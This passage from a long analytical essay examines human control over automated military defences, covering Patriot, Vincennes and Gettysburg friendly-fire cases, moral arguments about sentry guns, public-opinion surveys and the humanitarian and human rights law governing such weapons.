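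Several misunderstandings reinforced one another. An operator reported a military identification code that had probably come from a different aircraft, which was on the ground at the airport. The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings seemed suspicious, although a civilian crew might not have heard them or realised the warnings were for them. The network had also given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a descending American aircraft far away, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead.

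Bode and Watts attribute the Vincennes case more to the complexity of the system and the strain on the crew than to too little trust in automation, which people sometimes cite as the cause. No Aegis cruiser had been in combat before, and several senior people in the control room were uncomfortable with the computerised equipment. The navy responded with a seven-year research project and changes to the displays. Telling operators to be more sceptical of software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to notice that the software was right.

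### Stray fire from guns

Gun accidents can leave operators even less time for judgment. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun on another American ship, USS Jarrett, was in automatic target-acquisition mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri. The Phalanx applies three tests to a target, and none of them checks for a friendly ship behind it. An operator could hardly have noticed the problem and stopped the burst in time. Commanders could have prevented the accident by keeping the ships out of each other's line of fire or by blocking the gun from firing in that direction.

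In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha. Early press reports blamed a computer fault, and the accident became a famous example of a robot killing people. South Africa's official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure that let the gun swing out of its safe sector. The cause remains in dispute. If the inquiry was right, the accident is poor evidence about automated targeting, because the software did not target the soldiers. A strong mechanical stop would have protected them under either explanation.

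### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Friendly fire has continued with newer computers. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s near the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the missiles destroyed one jet and narrowly missed the other, but caused no deaths or major injuries.

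The navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several factors that contributed to the shootdown. The ships had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had launched their first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours before. The Houthis then fired drones and cruise missiles at them sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, which put more strain on the people and their equipment.

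Like the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, the crew of the Gettysburg had good reason to expect missiles. Friendly jets were also returning to the carrier, so friendly traffic was heavy when the danger from the enemy was greatest. A base that launches drones during a raid will have the same difficulty when the drones return.

### Tower 22 and the missed threat

In January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Early press reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone. Those reports relied on unnamed officials speaking before any full investigation, so they should not count as a finding.

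Each possible explanation calls for a different remedy. If the radar never detected the drone, an operator could not have judged it, and the base needed a better sensor or one mounted higher. If the radar detected the drone but someone mistook it for a friendly one, the base needed better identification. If the crew recognised the threat but had no weapon that could stop it, neither change would have been enough.

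Investigators often have less evidence after a missed threat than after a wrongful engagement. A launch leaves a record of the track, the order and the missile, but a drone that never appeared on the screen may leave no record until it explodes. Tower 22 also shows why a defence should not be judged only by its friendly-fire accidents, since a crew can avoid them all by never firing.

### Comparing the causes

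The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Iranian airliner have the fullest public accounts, and each involved failures of several kinds.

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iranian airliner, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Aircraft's identification reply failed | Interference created a false track | Radar data largely correct |
| Software | Missile criteria too broad | False track classed as a ballistic missile | Worked as designed, but could not recognise aircraft types |
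| Interface | Symbol showed a missile coming at the crew | Making a launcher ready also let it fire | Track number reused for another aircraft |
| Training | Crew taught to trust the system | Fixed drills, little practice with doubtful tracks | Crew new to combat with Aegis |
| Command | Battery lacked a full picture of the airspace | Preparatory order caused a launch | Ship fighting gunboats close to an airfield |

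A requirement for human approval would not have prevented the loss of the Tornado or the airliner, since people decided to fire in both cases. It might have saved the F/A-18 if the operators had been required to approve firing at that particular track, but they believed the missile was real. Better information would have helped in all three cases, although each crew needed different information. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know which friendly aircraft were nearby, and the Vincennes crew needed a clear display of whether the airliner was climbing.

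The causes are also related, because unreliable software can lead to poor training if commanders expect the next upgrade to fix the problem. According to Bode and Watts, the US Army knew about Patriot's classification errors before the war and repeatedly claimed that a technical solution was close. These claims made it seem less urgent to tell operators about the errors. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor identification in many exercises had never led to a lasting fix.

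*Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including those involving Patriot and the Vincennes, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It also examines the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Investigators often blame operators first because their actions come last and are easiest to see. Hawley similarly criticises the Pentagon for putting off most serious testing with users until a system is nearly finished, when there is seldom time or money to redesign it.

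None of the three cases involved one operator overseeing too many weapons. Each Patriot accident had several people and one urgent track, and the Vincennes had a whole control room crew. The cases suggest that a low number of weapons per person does not guarantee good judgment, but we cannot use them to estimate how much worse judgment becomes with each additional weapon.

### Whether minimal control has become normal

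Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied accidents involving four of them. They argue that armies have gradually come to accept a very small role for the operator. Each upgrade transferred another task to software, so the operator who once controlled the weapon now mostly monitors it. Armies still expect that person to understand the software, notice its mistakes and overrule it in time.

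They call the resulting control "meaningless" for two reasons. The system is often too fast and complex for operators to think a decision through. The term "human control" has also come to mean less over the years, so having someone at a console may now be enough to satisfy the requirement. Hawley saw this with an American rule that requires "positive human control", a term the rule has never clearly defined. In his experience, officials sometimes considered the rule satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

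Bode and Watts describe this acceptance as a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate that no government had to announce. They fear that it will undermine United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, because armies may interpret a treaty's demand for human control by the standards of existing air defences. They say that real control over a particular attack requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation around them, and be able to question the system's recommendation and abort the attack.

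An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, hours after Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops. According to Iranian officials, the crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles and could not reach their superiors for permission to fire. They had about ten seconds to interpret a track on a short-range radar. Bode and Watts think the weapon was probably in manual mode, because an airliner does not fly like a cruise missile and should not have matched the software's criteria. A person therefore probably decided to fire, but had almost none of what was needed to make that decision well.

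A Russian-made Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The launcher seems to have operated without the command and radar vehicles that usually accompany it, so its crew had little chance of distinguishing an airliner from a military transport. The accident is strong evidence that firing without a proper air picture is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about automation, because nobody has established publicly how much of the engagement was automatic.

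Bode and Watts describe the operator's position persuasively, but their claim about a norm goes further than their cases can support. They chose the four systems for close study because each had shot down an aircraft by mistake, so the sample can show how control fails but not that it usually fails. They also write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use a veto, yet they quote the British finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The crew's training and lack of information explain that accident better than time pressure does.

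Militaries have also sometimes restored human control. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Bode and Watts acknowledge this change but do not regard it as a fundamental reassessment of automation. They are right that someone at a higher headquarters may understand a track no better than the operator does. But a military that had fully accepted minimal human control would have had little reason to require another person's approval.

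A norm may also apply only to certain targets. An army can accept a few seconds of supervision over a gun that shoots at mortar bombs without accepting it for a gun aimed at people. Bode and Watts's argument is most worrying where armies take the equipment and habits they use against mortar bombs and apply them to people.

### Accidents and attacks stopped

Defenders of automation can reply that accident reports leave out most of the benefits. In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that crews did not engage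 another six missiles because they were not expected to land anywhere important.

Withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire was a precaution that might have left it unable to stop a missile in time. Hawley says there is often too little time to ask the air force for permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, and the system did not fire again in that war. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass attack, because operators who insist on checking every target could let missiles through.

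Patriot's results against missiles are a good argument for automatic defence, but they don't excuse the accidents. The Defense Science Board praised those results but also called for more operator control. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas crews in Iraq faced nine missiles amid about 41,000 friendly flights. Better identification could have saved the two aircraft without letting any missiles through.

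It is also hard to weigh lives lost against lives saved. The three deaths are known, but the number of people the nine missiles would have killed depends on where they would have landed and who had taken shelter. Even the number of missiles stopped can be uncertain. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a long public dispute over the 1991 results. Bode and Watts give official success rates of 79 per cent over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel, and a congressional estimate of less than 9 per cent. Part of the difference arose because officials had counted an interception when a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, even if the Scud survived.

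#### What to divide the accidents by

The two losses of 2003 look frequent or extremely rare depending on the comparison. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrongful, or 18 per cent. Compared with 41,000 friendly flights, two losses are about one in 20,000. If each flight could have appeared on the radar of all 60 batteries, there were about 2.5 million chances for a mistake (41,000 × 60), and less than one loss per million chances. The true number of chances was lower because most flights never came near most batteries, but the Defense Science Board also thought it was in the millions.

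All three figures can be correct because they measure different things. A pilot would want to know the risk per flight, and an engineer might want to know how often the software misjudges a friendly aircraft. An operator about to approve a launch needs the first figure, the share of launches that are wrong. That share is high because real threats are rare, which is also why most alarms at a quiet fence are false.

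These figures do not measure how well the operators did their job, because that would require a count of every false track that reached them, including those they rejected. If crews fired at two false tracks, the accident record would be the same whether they had rejected 98 others, and so caught 98 per cent of the software's mistakes, or had seen only those two and caught none.

Patriot may have produced many more false tracks than the two that ended in losses. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries in 2003 and described operators seeing targets that did not exist, as well as friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. Crews may have recognised some of these errors and held fire. In other cases, the software may have corrected the error or the track may have vanished before anyone had to decide. Only complete recordings of the crews' screens and orders could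 show how often a person prevented a wrongful engagement.

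## The moral arguments and what surveys show

Some people would object to letting software decide to kill even if it never made a mistake, so even a complete record of Patriot's mistakes would not settle whether an army may do so. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, calls an objection contingent if better technology could answer it and non-contingent if no technology could. The main arguments for automated defence are also contingent, because each depends on a prediction that the weapons will save lives.

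### Sparing guards and holding fire

Protecting soldiers is a good reason to replace guards with guns, but not to let the guns fire without an operator's decision. An army should not expose its soldiers to avoidable danger, and a gun can do much of a guard's dangerous work. Both premises are hard to dispute, but a gun that an operator fires from a distance protects the guard just as well as one that fires by itself.

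Automated guns might also kill fewer people by mistake. Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person because they are frightened, angry or exhausted, and a gun is never any of these. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could show more restraint than soldiers for reasons like this, and Velez-Green adds laziness, low morale and a desire for revenge to these human failings. Perhaps the best reason is that a machine does not have to protect itself when it is unsure what it has detected.

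Replacing a guard with a turret could raise the certainty needed to justify shooting. Suppose someone approaches a guard and is an attacker with probability *p*. If the guard holds fire against an attacker, the guard dies. If the guard shoots a harmless person, that person dies. Someone who gives the two deaths equal weight will shoot when *p* is above 50 per cent. If a turret replaces the guard and its loss counts as a hundredth of a death, shooting is justified only if 0.01*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 99 per cent. However, an attacker who gets past the turret may kill people in the barracks. If holding fire against an attacker leads to 0.2 deaths on average, the threshold falls to 83 per cent.

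It is possible to wait longer before firing when no guard is there to be harmed, so a remote operator can do this too. An automatic gun will wait only if someone programs it to, and the SGR-A1 reportedly treats everyone in the DMZ as an enemy, a rule under which there is no reason to wait.

Feelings can also stop soldiers from shooting. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells Paul Scharre's story about a girl in Afghanistan who herded goats around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, though an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. Because a machine would lack pity as well as fear, researchers would need recordings of many real engagements, including those in which soldiers held their fire, to find out whether removing all emotion would save lives overall.

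### Whether automatic guns deter attack

Velez-Green mainly argues that autonomous sentry guns make war less likely. He reasons that leaders often start wars when they expect to gain territory, resources or political leverage and think they have a good chance of winning. In his view, a gun that operates without fatigue and fires without human permission makes an attack more likely to fail, so North Korea is less likely to attempt one. He is replying to campaigners and to Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, who feared that robots would make states more willing to go to war.

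Unlike the arguments about safety and restraint, the deterrence argument favours veto mode over approval mode. But a weapon can deter only an enemy who knows or suspects what it can do, and Velez-Green also argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode. Rumours of such a mode may still deter, though a public denial must weaken them. A determined enemy can also plan around the guns, as Hamas did in 2023. Attacks that never happened leave no record, so one failure does not refute the deterrence argument, but it is also very hard to confirm.

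Velez-Green accepts that a state might call a weapon defensive while preparing to attack with it. He proposes that defensive guns stay in one place and have too short a range to strike deep into a neighbouring country, and that states agree on ways to verify how they are used. These limits would help, but a fixed gun still frees soldiers from guard duty, and commanders could use those soldiers in an attack.

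### Dignity and surrender

Heyns and Peter Asaro, the campaigner against autonomous weapons, have argued that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it always picks the right target. They reason that human dignity forbids treating people as mere objects, so killing someone can respect that dignity only if somebody who understands the value of a life has considered whether to take it. Software lacks that understanding, so in their view letting it decide violates the victim's dignity.

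Critics reply that dignity is a vague concept and that it may not matter to the victim who or what made the decision. Soldiers also kill people without considering them as individuals, for example with artillery. The objection is hardest to defend when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. If guns under human operators would kill ten farmers along a border and fully automatic guns would kill six, anyone who rejects the automatic guns for the sake of dignity has to accept four more deaths. Some people will accept this, just as some reject torture even if it would save lives, but they should acknowledge that more people would die.

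The objection also applies to some human operators. If an operator approves a shot after two seconds because the software has drawn a red frame around someone, nobody has really considered that person. Those who care about dignity should therefore ask how long the operator looked, as well as whether there was an operator.

A narrower objection concerns surrender. It is wrong to attack people who have given up or are too badly wounded to fight. Sentry guns cannot reliably recognise such people, as the Korean examples showed, so armies should not let the guns fire at people without a human decision. The best reply is that if someone at the fence stops and raises both hands, the gun can hold fire until a patrol arrives. If the surrender is false, the army may lose only a turret, although the patrol still takes a risk. But waiting protects only people who make a gesture the software recognises,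 and a frightened defector may keep walking because he thinks stopping looks suspicious. Better sensors could reduce these errors and so weaken this objection, but they would not answer the objection from dignity.

### Whether anyone answers for a wrong shot

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He thought that the programmer cannot foresee what a truly autonomous weapon will do, the commander cannot control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such a weapon is wrong because nobody can fairly be blamed if it kills the wrong people. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

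Defenders of the weapons reply that a programmer chose the rules and a commander chose to switch the weapon on, so either can be guilty of recklessness. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites Marcus Schulzke's point that armies already share responsibility in this way, since leaders limit what soldiers may do and answer for failing to prevent harm. Others reject Sparrow's first premise and doubt that a war becomes unjust because nobody can answer for a particular death.

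The reply is convincing for a sentry gun that stands in one place and fires at warm, moving shapes. If it kills a farmer, anyone who knew its design should have expected roughly that result, and a person chose to point it at a field. Sparrow's argument is stronger against a large network in which several programs, each working as designed, combine to produce an error that nobody foresaw.

### Mortar bombs, mortar teams and people at a fence

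These objections do little to rule out shooting down a mortar bomb, because a bomb has no dignity to violate and cannot surrender. Responsibility still matters, because the gun may hit a helicopter or drop fragments on a house. The arguments for automation are strongest here, since the bomb is certainly dangerous and an operator has only seconds to respond.

A person at a fence may be harmless or may surrender, and an operator can usually watch them for longer. All three objections apply, and the case for automatic fire depends mostly on deterrence or the fear of a mass attack. Approval mode meets the objections only if the operator has time to look before approving.

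A drone strike on a mortar team is harder to classify. Defenders have a much better reason to attack people who have just fired at a barracks than someone who has merely walked towards a fence. But the targets are still people, so the objections from dignity and surrender apply in full, and the drone may also find someone else at the launch point. The need for speed is a weaker justification than it is for the C-RAM gun, because the strike cannot stop a bomb that is already in the air. It can stop the next one, which is urgent if the team is firing every few seconds. If the firing has ended, a crew can usually take several minutes to establish who is there. An army that let an armed drone automatically strike the launch points C-RAM identifies would be using the reasons for automatic defence against shells to justify the automatic killing of people.

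### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Sparrow worried that nobody would be to blame, but after an accident people usually blame someone, often the person nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how an operator with little control over an automated system can end up bearing most of the responsibility for its failure. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

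One of Elish's cases closely resembles the position of an operator in veto mode. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The two junior pilots had most of their experience in highly automated aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then stopped because the computer rejected such an extreme reading, but sounded again each time a pilot began to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died about four minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots.

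Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An army could judge a sentry gun the same way. If the specification allowed ten seconds for a veto and the operator needed fifteen, the army would conclude that the gun had worked correctly and attribute the failure to the operator alone.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. A wrongful shooting at a border would be more like the air crash, because it would make the news at once and the log would show that someone had pressed a button or failed to press one.

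Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) tested how the public assigns blame, using three survey experiments on a representative American sample. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less as the machine became more autonomous. This suggests the public makes some allowance for limited control. But operators in approval mode may receive less of that allowance, because they appear to be fully in control even when they have five seconds and a blurred picture. Military investigators cleared the crew in one of the two Patriot accidents of 2003 and recommended a reprimand after the other.

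#### When the commander, designer or state is responsible

Devitt discusses a test that helps to decide when it is fair to blame an operator. The test comes from the philosophy of free will, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have applied it to autonomous weapons. To be morally responsible for an action, a person needs "guidance control" over it. The person must be able to reason about the action beforehand, take ethical considerations into account and act differently because of them. The decision must also be the person's own, free of coercion or manipulation. An operator who watches one man for ten minutes can meet these conditions, but one who has to approve a shot before understanding the situation cannot, even with a working stop button.

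Responsibility then passes to the people who could have given the operator enough time. In the earlier queue model, one operator monitoring thirty guns made most decisions too late. A commander who knows this will happen and still chooses veto mode has accepted that the guns may kill people whom nobody has judged. If the commander asked for three operators and the defence ministry sent one, much of the blame belongs to the ministry, but the commander could still have switched some guns off or kept them in approval mode.

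A designer is responsible if the display hides uncertainty that the software has recorded, or if the company promises, without testing it, that one person can run thirty guns. The ministry may also be responsible, but that does not excuse the designer.

Operators remain responsible for what they had time to see and understand. They may also have some duty to report that the job is impossible. But operators as young and junior as those at Israel's consoles are in a poor position to challenge an army's staffing plan.

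### What polls have asked

Campaigners often cite public opposition to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports on a survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Ipsos conducted online in 28 countries in December 2020. Of the respondents, 62 per cent opposed the use of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, about 66 per cent of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, and 53 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable.

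Support for lethal autonomous weapons varies widely by country. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an earlier poll with similar wording, found 50 per cent support in India. Among 500 people in Israel, 41 per cent were in favour and 41 per cent were opposed.

Recent American polls find large majorities in favour of human approval, but the size of the majority depends on the choices offered:

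- Fox News asked voters in 2026 whether a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, or whether AI alone should decide. The result was 93 per cent to 7.
- Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) describes a February poll of 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the published results show that 79 per cent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.
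- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) covers 2,200 adults. Asked whether military policy should require an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target, 73 per cent said yes, 12 per cent said no and 15 per cent were unsure.

Excluding respondents who were unsure raises the last majority from 73 to 85 per cent, so the three results are closer than they look. All three questions describe something like approval mode, but none specifies how long the operator has to decide or how many weapons the operator oversees. People who say that a human must decide are presumably imagining an operator who has time to look at the target.

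Opinion is more divided on developing the weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Views changed when respondents were told that another country was working on them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that asked about something close to automated base defence. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The least popular use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5,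 but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The wording may explain some of this tolerance, because it describes a defence and assumes that the targets really are enemies.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that believing AI benefits society predicted support for this system about four times as strongly as objecting to lethal autonomy on principle predicted opposition. The sample did not include South Korea or Israel, the two countries best known for sentry guns.

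### Experiments that change the circumstances

Because ordinary polls cannot show what would change people's minds, Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked Americans about autonomous weapons in different situations. Support rose when other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and people were much more willing to use them to protect American forces. The second result matters for base defence because the purpose of these weapons is to protect one's own soldiers.

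*Algorithmic Aversion?* tested how the risk of mistakes affects support for autonomous drones. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. With no information about errors, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of that choice, which implies about 13 per cent support. When the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make this mistake, the odds rose about tenfold again, which implies roughly 60 per cent. A larger advantage in accuracy for the autonomous drone made little further difference.

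A separate group of 300 people had guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. But most people preferred a human pilot even when the risks were equal, so accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

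Responsibility mattered less to participants than philosophers might expect. Telling them that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. The researchers found limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. They measured this concern partly by asking about a machine that executes prisoners, so the result may depend on participants' views on the death penalty.

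In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and support was highest in China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of people's views depends on their moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. Evidence of fewer mistakes should therefore persuade someone worried about accidents more easily than someone who believes that machines should never kill.

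### What soldiers think

Soldiers may be warier of fully autonomous weapons than civilians are. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, reports that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. This counts against the claim that only pacifists or people ignorant of war object to them.

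Soldiers' trust also depends on who is in danger. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a 2017 study in which American troops who coordinate air support trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, though some drone operators disputed the findings. Those drones had human pilots, so the study is only indirect evidence about automation. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at once to see which ones affect trust. The survey asked about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, a very different task from deciding within ten seconds whether to stop a gun. A survey of sentry gun operators after a month of night shifts would be more useful than either study.

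### What public opinion can establish

Some campaigners treat polls showing opposition to autonomous weapons as evidence of the "public conscience", a phrase from the laws of war. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objects that Horowitz's experiment measures when people set their moral concerns aside rather than what those concerns are. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defends the experiment and calls Carpenter's original survey "path-breaking".

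Both have a point. People may approve of something they think is wrong if they hear that it will save their own side, and their approval does not make it right. But whether a weapon kills fewer civilians is relevant to whether an army should use it, so people who change their minds when they learn that it does may be following their consciences.

Surveys can test the claim that nearly everyone finds these weapons abhorrent, and they can show when opinions rest on factual beliefs that might be wrong. A democratic government also has reason to care whether its citizens accept what its army does on their behalf. But majority opinion cannot make a bad argument about dignity valid, and it does not affect how well a camera recognises surrender.

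Pollsters have also mostly questioned people whom the weapons would protect. A farmer near the Gaza fence or a North Korean thinking of crossing the border into South Korea has more at stake than almost anyone in these samples, and might have strong views on how long an operator should look before firing.

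## The law and the military rules

In wartime, international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern how armies fight, protects civilians such as a farmer near a border fence. This law already applies to automated weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out the law's main requirements for attackers, who must distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), avoid disproportionate harm to civilians (proportionality) and take feasible steps to protect them (precautions).

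Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, sets out these rules most fully. South Korea has joined the protocol. The United States and Israel accept the basic rules as customary law but have not joined. The protocol predates sentry guns and does not specify how many weapons one operator may monitor, so its effect depends on what the gun is firing at.

### A gun firing at a mortar round

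The rule of distinction is easy to follow when C-RAM fires at a mortar bomb, because a bomb falling on a barracks is plainly a military target. The legal risk comes from false tracks and from helicopters that cross the line of fire.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For C-RAM, the harm comes mainly from falling fragments, and the advantage is the protection of the base. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Software that picks the plan with the highest value saved, as in the earlier example of two guns and three drones, does not apply this test unless someone has set it to count harm to civilians against a plan.

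Commanders take most of the precautions before the attack, such as choosing self-destructing shells and barring fire in some directions. Under the protocol, defenders must also avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas as far as feasible, which matters for anti-drone turrets in cities. "Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An operator with five seconds to act can feasibly do very little, so veto mode is fairly easy to defend under this standard if the commander has chosen the site and the limits with care.

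### A drone striking the launch point

The radar cannot tell whether people who have fired a mortar are still lawful targets. Enemy soldiers remain lawful targets afterwards, unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A civilian who fires a mortar loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, counts the return from the firing position as part of that time. On this view, a villager whom insurgents pay to fire a single bomb is a lawful target on the way home but not while ploughing the next morning.

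The protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Much more verification is feasible with a drone that can circle for hours than with a gun. Artillery fire at a launch point in empty desert, while bombs are still landing, may therefore be lawful without further checks. A drone strike on the same evidence in a town, ten minutes after the last bomb, would be very hard to justify.

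Attackers must also call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is a civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If a drone attacks coordinates automatically, there may be nobody watching to call off the strike when children run into the yard. The need to stop the next bomb can justify some risk to bystanders, but only if someone has estimated that risk beforehand.

### A sentry gun firing at a person

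When one person is alone in a field, the lawfulness of an attack depends almost entirely on distinction, and proportionality adds almost nothing. If the person is a civilian taking no part in the fighting, the attack is unlawful however great the military advantage, and if the person is an enemy fighter, there are no civilians nearby to harm.

The protocol requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. When Britain joined, it said it would apply this presumption only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Even on the British reading, a warm shape on a thermal camera usually leaves substantial doubt unless there is other evidence, such as a visible rifle.

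An army may close a strip of land and warn civilians to stay out, but civilians who enter it remain civilians. Entry is some evidence of hostile intent, and it is stronger evidence in a fenced and mined zone than in an unmarked field, but someone still has to weigh it in each case. An order to fire at everyone who crosses a line is therefore unlawful where the army knows that civilians cross it, even if an operator must press the button.

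The protocol also forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. A gun in veto mode has to recognise such people before it fires, or give the operator enough time to do so.

The duty to take precautions is stricter for sentry guns than for C-RAM because operators have more time. If someone needs twenty minutes to reach the fence, an operator can zoom in, speak to them or send a patrol. An army might argue that its operator could do none of this while watching thirty guns. That argument has some merit in a surprise attack, since the law does not require an army to have unlimited staff. It is much weaker on an ordinary night, because the people who planned the defence also have a duty to verify targets, and they chose to put thirty guns on one console. No court appears to have decided how far an army may rely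 on a shortage of time that its own staffing created.

### Guarding a border in peacetime

Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. On a quiet border, a soldier who stops people from crossing is doing police work, and human rights law governs any use of force. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing, and governments cannot suspend that rule even in an emergency.

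Under United Nations principles from 1990, officers may shoot at people mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, when less extreme means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should normally identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to obey. The principles are not a treaty, but courts use them to interpret the right to life.

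In war, a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier. Under human rights law, what someone is about to do matters more than which side they belong to, because a government at peace can normally arrest people and must protect everyone within its power. An operator therefore may not shoot an unarmed man climbing a fence, even if the operator knows he is a smuggler.

Replacing a guard with a turret also removes one of the most common legal grounds for shooting, self-defence. A guard may fire at someone who attacks him with an axe, but the same attack on an unmanned turret puts only property at risk, unless destroying the turret would immediately endanger someone else.

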